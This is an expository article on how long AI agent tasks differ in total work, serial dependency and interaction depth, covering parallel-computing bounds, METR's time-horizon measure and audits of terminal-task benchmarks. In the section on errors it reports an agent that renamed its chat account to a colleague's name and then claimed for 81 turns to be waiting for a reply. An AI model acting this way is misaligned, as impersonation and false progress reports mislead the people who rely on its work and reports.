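# Serial dependency and decomposability in long AI agent tasks

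## How much work a task holds and how much of it must happen in order

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading what they return. Researchers often describe the harder tasks they give to agents as "long-horizon", meaning roughly that the tasks take many steps. A task can take many steps because it has many pieces that have little to do with one another, as when somebody has to translate sixty product labels. Such a task is decomposable, which means several workers can each take a share and pass little information between them. A task can also take many steps because each step needs the result of the one before it, as when a doctor has to read the result of one test to know which test to order next. Such a task has serial dependency, and extra workers do not make it faster.

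An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and writes a reply that contains one or more commands. The harness, the software around the model, runs the commands and returns the output, and the model reads it and writes its next reply. A turn is one reply and the result that follows it. In the terminal tasks studied in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a reply may contain a whole script with branches and loops, although the harness limits the length of the reply, cuts off long outputs and stops waiting for slow commands. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness. The wider sense suits long tasks better, because the harness largely determines what the model can still see at turn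 200.

### Work, span and the number of workers

Decades ago, when computer scientists began to build machines with several processors, they dealt with the question of order by drawing a computation as a graph. Each step is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if the second step needs the first step's result. The work, *W*, is the total time of all the steps. The span, *S*, is the total time of the steps on the longest path along the arrows. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* uses these names, while a survey by Blelloch and Maggs, also titled *Parallel Algorithms*, calls the span "depth". The ratio *W/S*, called the task's parallelism, is the largest speed-up that any number of workers can achieve.

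A task of sixty ten-minute steps contains 600 minutes of work. Its span, the time taken by the longest path of dependent steps, is 10 minutes if the steps are independent and 600 minutes if each step needs the one before it.

In any stretch of time, *p* workers can do at most *p* times as much as one worker, so they need at least *W/p* to finish. They also cannot finish before the longest chain does, which takes *S* however many workers there are. The finishing time is therefore at least the larger of *W/p* and *S*.

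There is also a limit in the other direction, provided that the workers follow a greedy schedule, in which nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. Measure time in rounds of one step each. In a full round all *p* workers are busy. In a slack round fewer than *p* steps are ready, so the workers do every one of them. The longest remaining chain must begin with a ready step, which means that each slack round shortens it by one, and there can be at most *S* slack rounds. Each of them also completes at least one step. If there are *i* slack rounds, then, at most *W − i* steps remain for the full rounds, and the total time is at most *i* + (*W − i*)/*p*. This is largest when *i* equals *S*, which gives

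time with *p* workers ≤ *S* + (*W − S*)/*p*.

Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved the same bound slightly differently, by starting from a schedule with unlimited processors and letting *p* processors work through its rounds one after another. The greedy version is an exercise in *Homework 5* from an MIT course on performance engineering. A greedy schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible one, so for most purposes *W*, *S* and *p* are all a planner needs to know.

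The finishing times for the sixty steps are below, in minutes, along with those for a task of intermediate shape that has six separate chains of ten steps.

| Workers | Sixty independent steps | Six chains of ten | One chain of sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 600 |

A single person takes ten hours on each of the three tasks, so a measure built on human completion time, such as the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR reports, cannot distinguish them. The figures also overstate how quickly large teams would finish, because Brent's model ignores the time that processors spend fetching data and communicating. That time can be considerable for people or agents who must explain their results to one another.

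Amdahl's law is the best-known warning about adding processors. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential. Amdahl argued that even if special-purpose machines cut that share by a factor of two or three, total throughput could rise only five to seven times. The 1967 paper has no formula, but the usual one appears in Gustafson (1988), *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. If a fraction *f* of the work is serial, the speed-up with *p* processors is 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*p*), which can never exceed 1/*f*. If ten of the sixty steps form a chain that must finish before the other fifty can start, and those fifty are independent, *f* is one sixth and the ceiling is six. Sixty workers reach about 5.5. Gustafson objected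 that people seldom hold the problem fixed. Given more processors, they run a finer simulation, and the extra work is nearly all parallel. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Gustafson and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on programs with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%, where the fixed-size formula would allow roughly 110 to 200. These results are consistent with the formula because the problems had grown with the machine. Similarly, when extra agents are cheap, their users may give them more to do, and the work of a project then grows without its span growing much.

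Project managers call the longest chain the critical path. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) traces the critical path method to a scheduling project that began in December 1956 at the chemical company DuPont, with the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Kelley and Walker (1959) described the method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. A planner lists the activities, their durations and which ones must come first. Working forward from the start gives the earliest time each activity can start, and working back from the finish gives the latest time it can start without delaying the project. The difference is the activity's float. Suppose that forty of the sixty steps form a chain and twenty are free. With enough workers, the project takes 400 minutes and each free step has 390 minutes of float, so doing a free step faster doesn't shorten the project. Each minute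 saved on a step in the chain shortens it by a minute. This assumes that the planner can draw the graph beforehand. An agent in unfamiliar software often can't, because it learns what the next step is only from the output of the last.

### What happens when a step goes wrong

Suppose each of the sixty steps succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the task counts as done only if every step is right. The chance of success is then 0.99^60, or about 55%. At 99.9% per step, it would be about 94%. The arrows in the graph don't affect this calculation, so if nobody checks the work, sixty steps that don't depend on each other fail as often as a chain of sixty.

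The difference appears once someone checks the results and has time to redo what is wrong. With independent steps, a checker at the end can send back only the bad pieces. After one such repair, each piece is wrong only if it failed twice, a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the whole task succeeds 99.4% of the time. The repair takes about six minutes of labour on average. In the chain, an error in step 10 spoils everything built on it, so even a checker who traces the fault must have 51 steps redone, which takes 510 minutes. A checker who can see only that the final answer is wrong must have all sixty redone, and that second attempt raises the chance of success to only 79%. A reliable check after every step would bring the chain back to 99.4% with the same small amount of extra labour. A chain can therefore be made reliable, but it needs checks in the middle, where it may be much harder to tell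 whether a result is right.

The independence of errors is a strong assumption. An agent that has misread the required label format may get all sixty labels wrong, and a second attempt with the same misreading will not help.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes in failed agent runs often show long after they are made. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, marking the earliest fault that led to each failure and the point where the failure showed. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the symptom was 67% of the run. In a sixty-step run, that would mean a mistake at about step 11 that showed some forty steps later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record had already contradicted the error, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot be used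 to estimate how often agents catch their errors and go on to succeed. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, and note that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. A count of the steps an agent took may therefore reflect the agent's mistakes as much as the length of the task.

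### Five things that "long" can mean

When people call a task long, they may mean something other than its work or span. Three other quantities matter for agents, and a task can be high on some of the five and low on others.

Converting ten thousand photographs from one file format to another is a lot of work, but no conversion needs the result of any other. An agent can write one script, run it and be finished.

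A task with a long span can still be easy for an agent. One example is putting a number through a scrambling function a thousand times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The span is a thousand operations, and so is the work, which can never be less than the span. An agent can do all of this in one turn with a short loop in a script. Each operation uses only the previous result, and there is nothing to plan.

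Interaction depth is the fewest rounds of acting and then reading the result that a task requires. For example, a program might have five wrong settings and stop at the first one it meets, reporting only that one in an error message nobody could have predicted. An agent that reads each message, corrects the setting and reruns the program needs six turns to get it working. Somebody who knew the faults in advance could send all five corrections at once, in any order. Work and span are both small here, and the task is long only because the agent does not know what the faults are. Huang and colleagues define depth similarly, as the number of turns the best strategy needs in the worst situation the instruction leaves open. A dependency between two commands adds a turn when the model has to see something it could not list beforehand, but not when a script can handle the dependency by branching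 on its own output.

Planning depth is the number of future steps an agent must take into account to choose its present step well. A chess problem may ask for only the first move of a forced mate in eight. The answer is a single move, given in a single reply, but its merit depends on up to fourteen further moves by the two sides. (This counts moves played. If every position that the solver examines counts as an operation, the work is large as well, so any comparison has to settle first what an operation is.)

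Dependency distance is the number of steps between a decision and the later step that relies on it. Suppose an agent chooses a reference number in the first of the sixty steps and quotes it in the last, with 58 unrelated forms to fill in between. The span is two steps, and the agent need not look ahead when it picks the number, but it must keep the number until the end. This distance depends on the order of work as well as on the task, because a second worker could quote the number as soon as the first had chosen it, reducing the distance to zero. It also differs from the amount of text a model can read at once. Chen and colleagues make this distinction, separating a long task from a long context, which belongs to the model, and from long-term memory, which belongs to the whole system. A harness can carry the number across any distance by writing it to a file. Chen and colleagues define a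 task's horizon less carefully, as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions the task requires. Unless one reads "sequential" very strictly, this definition covers work, span and interaction depth.

### Chains that become shorter when rearranged

A task as presented may have a far longer span than it needs. Addition is the standard example. Adding sixteen numbers by keeping a running total takes fifteen additions, each of which needs the total so far. Blelloch and Maggs describe adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the eight results in pairs, and so on, which still takes fifteen additions but cuts the longest chain to four. If each of the sixty ten-minute steps added one more figure to a total, thirty workers could finish in six rounds, or one hour, instead of the ten hours the chain takes as written.

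The rearrangement works because addition is associative, so the grouping of the numbers does not affect the sum. Rearrangement also works in much less obvious cases. Brent showed that any arithmetic expression with *n* distinct variables and constants, however deeply its brackets nest, has an equivalent form that enough processors can evaluate in about 4 log₂ *n* steps. That form may need up to roughly ten times the original number of operations. In *Data Parallel Algorithms*, Hillis and Steele (1986) reported success with parallel methods even on problems that "at first glance seem inherently serial".

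The difficulty of a task therefore depends on its irreducible chain, the span that remains after the best known rearrangement. This length can shrink as people find better ones. Mergesort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, has a longest chain proportional to *n*, the length of the list, if it merges item by item. A parallel way of merging cut the chain to about log *n* × log log *n*, and a later refinement, which starts merging before the halves are fully sorted, cut it to about log *n*. There may be no such shortcut for the scrambling function fed with its own output, but the failure to find one seldom proves that none exists. A shortcut helps only an agent that finds it. An agent that adds up a column of figures line by line still faces the full chain and has to carry the total correctly from each line to the next.

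## Human completion time in METR's task suite

The most widely quoted measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates the human completion time at which an agent has a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. The calculation doesn't record which steps of a task depend on others, so a long horizon might show that an agent can follow a long chain of dependent steps, or only that it can get through a lot of work.

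### From human times to a horizon

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no reliable timing, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The people who do the tasks know little about them beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the code well might finish the same task much faster.

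Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the length of the task, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted *h* and β are the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving the formula for *t* shows that the horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

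The second case is close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its horizon was about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. On a curve with those values, doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not agents, which are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

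### The suite and its latest results

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, none longer than 30 hours. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The estimates of human completion time are rough. In METR's analysis, 80% of single human timings fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which probably makes the horizons of the strongest models too high. One attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could have been anywhere from zero to 60%.

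The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. By May 2026 the models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

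METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The original trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from a 40-hour work week to 167 hours would take about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the new pace.

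Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected, because if every task were half as long as METR believes, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

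The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the measured horizon. When METR excluded the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks, at which the model is unusually good. If so few tasks can change the result by 40%, the share of long tasks that contain long chains of dependent steps could plausibly change it too, and METR does not report that share.

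The new open-ended tasks suggest another limit. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also cites measurements inside AI companies in which horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

### What "serial human labor" measures

In a list of clarifications that METR published nine months after the original paper, Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A person working alone does everything serially, including things that could have been done in any order, so a ten-hour horizon does not necessarily mean ten hours of steps that each need the one before. The time that one expert needs is the work of the task, measured at that expert's pace,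 and is only an upper limit on the span.

A software project that would take one person 160 hours could consist of eighty unrelated two-hour tickets, such as small bugs in eighty different programs. Another project of the same length could be a chain of eighty two-hour steps, each starting from the result of the last. Extra people would speed up only the first project.

The projects also differ in what they require of an agent. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete about forty of the eighty tickets at the first attempt. If each ticket came with a reliable test and each new attempt were independent of the others, ten attempts per ticket would give the agent about a 92% chance of finishing all eighty. Under these assumptions, a two-hour horizon is nearly sufficient for 160 hours of work.

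The second "if" is wrong, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same tendency across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. All of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. If the eighty tickets were like METR's tasks, the GPT-5 agent would fail about 27 of them however often it tried. To finish the project, an agent has to be able to do the hardest ticket, which may require a horizon well above two hours.

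Even so, the agent would leave about 53 finished tickets, and a person could take over the others. In the chain, a step that the agent cannot do blocks everything after it. A single figure of 160 hours does not show that the tickets allow partial success in a way that the chain does not.

METR tries to keep the first kind of project out of its suite. Its tasks are supposed to be coherent units that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the eighty tickets would count as a two-hour task. METR's model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

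This rule excludes the extreme case, but it still allows projects that are largely parallel. A third 160-hour project might start with ten hours of design, continue with 70 tickets of two hours each that all rely on the design, and end with ten hours of fitting the pieces together. Nobody could split it trivially, yet its work is 160 hours and its span is 22 (the design, one ticket and the final assembly). Under METR's rule, the suite could include both this project and a true chain of 160 hours, plotted at the same length on the horizontal axis.

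Agents also follow a different chain of steps than people do. METR says that agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions. They look up fewer things, and they can often write code in one attempt that a person would develop by trial and error. A task that takes a person twenty rounds of trying something and reading the result may take an agent three. Even a perfect record of how METR's human testers worked would therefore give only a rough idea of the interaction depth that an agent faces.

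Kwa's examples show how loosely human time can track difficulty for a machine. Horizons on tasks that involve using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, though making coffee hardly has a longer chain of dependent steps than debugging a program. Within software, human time predicts success well. In its blog post on the original paper (2025), METR suggested that this was because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. That is a reasonable guess about agents of early 2025, but the number of actions in a row grows with both work and span, so either could explain the observation.

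### Why longer work may be easier to divide

Whether METR measures solo time or span matters little as long as the two rise together. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that they stop rising together at about the task lengths agents are now reaching.

The argument starts with an hour of debugging one failing test, which is nearly impossible to divide among people because the right next action depends on everything that came before and on the exact state of the code. Giving one colleague the error message and another the line to change would only lose time. The argument then moves to an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, which has recognisable parts that keep affecting one another. For example, the game logic turns out to need something from the graphics, so it is probably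 fastest for one person to do it all in a day.

In a month-long project, by contrast, one person can build a shop's checkout page while another builds the inventory panel, and a document that sets out how the parts connect becomes worth writing. Projects of several person-years almost always have milestones and teams. Cotra concludes that human work becomes more decomposable as it gets longer, and that very few tasks take a year in the way that debugging one bug takes an hour. A possible exception is a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture. Most large software projects may be closer to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred thirty-second tasks rather than one long task.

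In its extreme form, the argument implies that beyond some task length, the ability to do longer tasks stops mattering. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving. Some would manage by dividing up the current goal, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to keep track of the whole project.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because even in carefully tracked projects, people benefit from a sense of the whole that the tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might itself take two months. This is a strong objection about integration work, since the division has to come first and may itself be a long series of dependent steps. If the design in the third project above took 80 hours instead of ten, the span would be at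 least 80 hours no matter how many agents were available. But Cotra also notes that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, and could maintain much more documentation and tracking than any human team would tolerate.

A very precise specification may divide some of the work in advance. Cotra observes that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, all of which would take one person weeks or months. On such extremely well-specified programs, the horizon seemed to exceed a hundred hours, when METR's suite put it at about 12. An exact specification settles how the parts must fit together, which could explain the longer horizon by keeping the chain of dependent steps short. But it also lets an agent test each part before building on it, so the chain could instead have been long but easy to check along the way. These projects alone therefore do not show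 that the work was decomposable.

### Team time, and growth faster than exponential

Cotra reports a proposal from a METR colleague, identified only as "Tom", that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs. The colleague is very probably Tom Cunningham, because Cotra's post links to an X account named "testingham" and Kwa's note mentions a METR colleague of that name.

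For a large enough team, team time is close to the span plus the time members spend explaining things to one another. Cotra writes that team time and solo time had been very similar for the tasks in METR's suite at the time, which ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours. If so, METR's older results can't be used to tell which of the two governs success, because they would look about the same either way.

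Above that range, team time and solo time could diverge quickly, and the solo time agents can handle would then grow faster than exponentially even if the team time they can handle kept doubling at a steady rate. Suppose that team time and solo time are equal up to 20 hours, but that a team needs 40 hours for what takes one person 80, and 80 hours for what takes one person 320. Each doubling of team time beyond 20 hours then corresponds to two doublings of solo time, so METR's curve would bend upwards at 20 hours and continue at twice the old rate. If a big enough team could finish any project within 200 hours, agents that passed 200 hours of team time could handle projects of any length in solo time. How sharply the curve bends therefore depends on how team time grows with the size of a project, which nobody has measured for tasks like METR's.

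Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also take faster-than-exponential growth seriously. Kwa calls one case for it, which doesn't involve teams, "a good argument". The argument is that an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do whatever people can, would have an infinite time horizon, because it would not start failing at any task length that people could handle. A curve that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than that if such an AI is ever to exist.

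A simple model of this has each doubling take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes only 5% less, they need 80 months, and if the time does not shrink, the horizon always stays finite. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the rate of shrinkage, which existing data hardly constrain. Kwa reports that the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures timelines model can shift the arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The argument also gives no reason to expect the bend at a week rather than at a year.

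The two arguments lead to different predictions for long tasks that are hard to divide. If Cotra is right about the cause, the horizon should start growing much faster on large software projects but continue at its old pace on problems like the mathematician's conjecture. If agents are approaching a general ability to persist at tasks of any length, it should grow much faster on both.

So far there is little sign of a take-off. Cotra wrote in March that, if the conjecture was true, solo time should start growing faster "about now", and guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. In January METR had put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. The horizon reported in November was about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A take-off should have shortened the doubling time, and no shortening is visible,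 though the comparison is imperfect because the suite has changed. A work week may also be too short for the effect to show, since in Cotra's account the projects that divide well are month-long ones.

According to Kwa, Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so their lengths are estimated. If the estimates tend to be too high, that alone will make the curve bend upwards.

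### Where an extra hour adds no difficulty

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed METR's data without this assumption. They gave each task its own difficulty, inferred from which models passed it, and then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to see how difficulty varies with human time. Their model also accounted for similarities between tasks in the same family and the tendency of repeated runs to give similar results.

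The spline is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that can do most three-minute tasks can therefore do nearly as many 30-minute ones, so a tenfold rise in the horizon across this range represents much less progress than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian cross-validated the curves by testing their predictions on tasks left out of the fitting, and the new curves did better than the straight line on all twelve scores they calculated. The gain came largely from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

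The finding shows how the decomposability in Cotra's argument might appear in data on longer tasks. If month-long tasks are bundles of week-long ones, and agents can repair the pieces that fail, the spline should flatten again somewhere beyond a week, and horizons would then grow quickly across the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian warn that newly built, longer tasks may well produce unusually flat or steep stretches, which the usual checks on a straight-line fit would miss.

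Second, it shows that a flat stretch is weak evidence of decomposability on its own. The only one is between two and 30 minutes, where tasks should be hardest to divide by Cotra's reasoning. Something other than decomposability must make a 30-minute task in METR's suite about as easy for a model as a three-minute one. Perhaps the extra minutes go into reading and typing, which add little difficulty for a model, but the data don't record how people spent the time.

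### Measurements that would separate work from span

The most direct test would be to time teams on tasks that METR has already timed with individuals. If one team of *p* people takes time *T* to do work *W*, and nobody is idle while a step is ready, bounds from parallel computing theory put the span between (*pT* − *W*)/(*p* − 1) and *T*. Eight people would need 38 hours for the project with the ten-hour design, so its span would be between about 21 and 38 hours. A team of seventy would need 22 hours, which would narrow the range to between 20 and 22. Real teams also spend time talking, which would make the lower limit too high, so the test would have to measure that time separately.

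Researchers could also record people as they work alone, note which earlier results each step used, and draw the dependency graph from that. This needs no extra workers, but one person's recording shows the chain of dependent steps that person followed, which may be longer than the task requires. Recordings of two or three different people doing the same task would give some idea of how much the chain can be shortened.

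Either measurement could be added to a model like Nguyen and Fithian's as a second predictor of difficulty beside solo time. Testing it would require groups of tasks with the same solo time, ideally 40 hours or more, and very different spans, since shorter tasks may not differ enough. If agents failed more often on the long chains than on the divisible projects, span would explain some of the difficulty now attributed to human time in METR's chart. If they failed equally often, solo time would be an adequate measure. The obstacle is cost. The eight-person team would use 304 paid hours on a project that takes one person 160, and in January 2026 METR had no human timings, even of individuals, for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

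## Terminal tasks measured by the fewest turns that suffice

Timing teams of people is expensive, but a cheap model can attempt the same task many times. Huang and colleagues used repeated attempts to measure interaction depth, the fewest turns in which a task can be done. They told an agent how many turns it had, stopped it at that limit, and looked for the smallest limit at which it still succeeded. They audited 734 tasks from six datasets this way and then built 105 new ones. All are terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to install software, repair a service or process files.

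### Counting rounds of reading

A terminal task has an instruction, a computer in some starting state, a reference solution, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the state in which the agent leaves the computer. Huang and colleagues define the work, *W*∗, as the fewest lines of commands that complete the task when the person writing them knows the starting state exactly. If *a* is a sequence of commands that succeeds and |*a*| is its number of lines, then

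*W*∗ = min over *a* of |*a*|.

Exploration and error recovery count towards depth but not towards *W*∗, because somebody who knows the starting state needs neither.

The instruction leaves some details open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings, and the agent cannot know them before it acts. Let *e* be one of the starting states that fit the instruction, and let π be a strategy, meaning a rule that chooses each reply from the instruction and the outputs so far. If π needs *n*(π, *e*) turns to succeed from *e*, the depth is

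*D*∗ = min over π of [max over *e* of *n*(π, *e*)].

In words, it is the best strategy's worst case.

For the program that stops at the first of its five wrong settings, *W*∗ is five lines, one per correction, and *D*∗ is the six turns counted earlier. Suppose each setting can be wrong in only three ways and the agent knows the fix for each. The agent can then write a script that runs the program, looks for the known error messages, applies the matching fix and repeats. Each correction still has to wait for the one before it, but *D*∗ falls to one turn.

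Depth therefore counts the times a model has to read something it could not have planned for. Optimisation theorists similarly count the rounds of questions an algorithm needs. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li and Liu, 2020) describes an adaptive model in which an algorithm may ask many questions in each round, but can use the answers only to choose questions for later rounds.

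Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could combine predictable steps into one reply by giving them artificial tasks with a cap of three turns. One kind of task listed ten independent steps in a file. Another listed ten steps that each needed the previous step's answer. Every step was readable from the start, so an agent could read either file, write one script for all ten steps and run it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in all 12 of their runs. An older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, went through the steps one or two turns at a time and never finished.

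For the control task, Huang and colleagues encrypted each step's instruction and data with the answer to the previous step. The model cannot write commands for an instruction it hasn't read, so every step takes its own turn, and no model finished within three turns. This chain had six steps, so its span was shorter than that of the readable ten-step chain, but its interaction depth was greater. A turn cap can therefore show how often an agent must stop and read, but it can badly underestimate the longest chain of dependent operations.

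### Finding the smallest cap

The caps for real tasks are 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns. A note at the end of the instruction gives the cap and advises the agent to batch its commands.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempts each task twice with no stated cap, although the harness stops it after 150 turns. If both attempts fail, the task gets no estimate. If one succeeds in seven turns, for example, caps of 10 and above count as passed, and the model then tries caps of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in that order, with up to two attempts at each. If it first succeeds at 3, the estimated depth is 3. GLM-5.3-Flash then attempts the task at caps below 3, and any success there replaces the estimate. The estimated work is the number of lines in the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments.

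The gaps between the caps make large depths imprecise. A task that an agent completes in 37 turns but fails at a cap of 20 gets a depth of 40, more than the agent used.

### Six datasets, mostly shallow

Language models generated four of the audited datasets, mainly to supply training tasks in bulk. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 14,600 tasks from combinations of topics, skills and levels of complexity. Tasks at the most complex level are meant to take more work, with workflows of 30 to 60 commands. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined published "skills" (packages of instructions for agents) into larger scenarios. *SETA* (2026) describes 4,567 environments, some adjusted to the ability of the model being trained. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (RST, 2026), a program starts from a task known to work and extends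 its solution over repeated rounds.

People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. *TerminalWorld* (2026) derived 1,530 tasks from 80,870 recordings of real terminal sessions. People reviewed 200 of those tasks, and the audit draws on those 200.

| Dataset | Tasks tried | Solved | Median turns without a cap | Median depth | Solved tasks with depth of 3 or less | Median lines of solution |
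|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 58 |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 7 | 2 | 92% | 204 |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 5 | 1 | 98% | 25 |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld | 85 | 68 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |

Of the 296 generated tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, 278, or 94%, had a depth of three or less. Nearly nine in ten of those from TMax and SETA had a depth of one, so a model could send every command in its first reply without reading any output. The generated tasks had longer solutions than the human ones, with a median of 68 lines against 17, but were no deeper. Only 6% had a depth of five or more, compared with 10% of the human ones. Even RST's repeated extensions seem to have added mostly work rather than depth.

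Earlier turn counts had suggested greater depth. Ivison and colleagues reported an average of 16.3 turns on TMax, measured with Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues reported 11.14 for the same dataset in a different harness, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 5.8 in its shortest successful runs. These averages cover different samples, and some may include failed runs. But Gemini's runs are public for 88 of the TMax tasks that Huang and colleagues measured. On those tasks, Gemini took a median of eight turns, while the median depth was one.

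Some of the extra turns are sensible caution. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on tasks that all of them had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.8 turns and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 7.3, largely because DeepSeek-V3.2 kept inspecting files before and after it changed them. Other turns are waste. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one harness, 32% of the tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, and one run contained 877 identical calls in a row.

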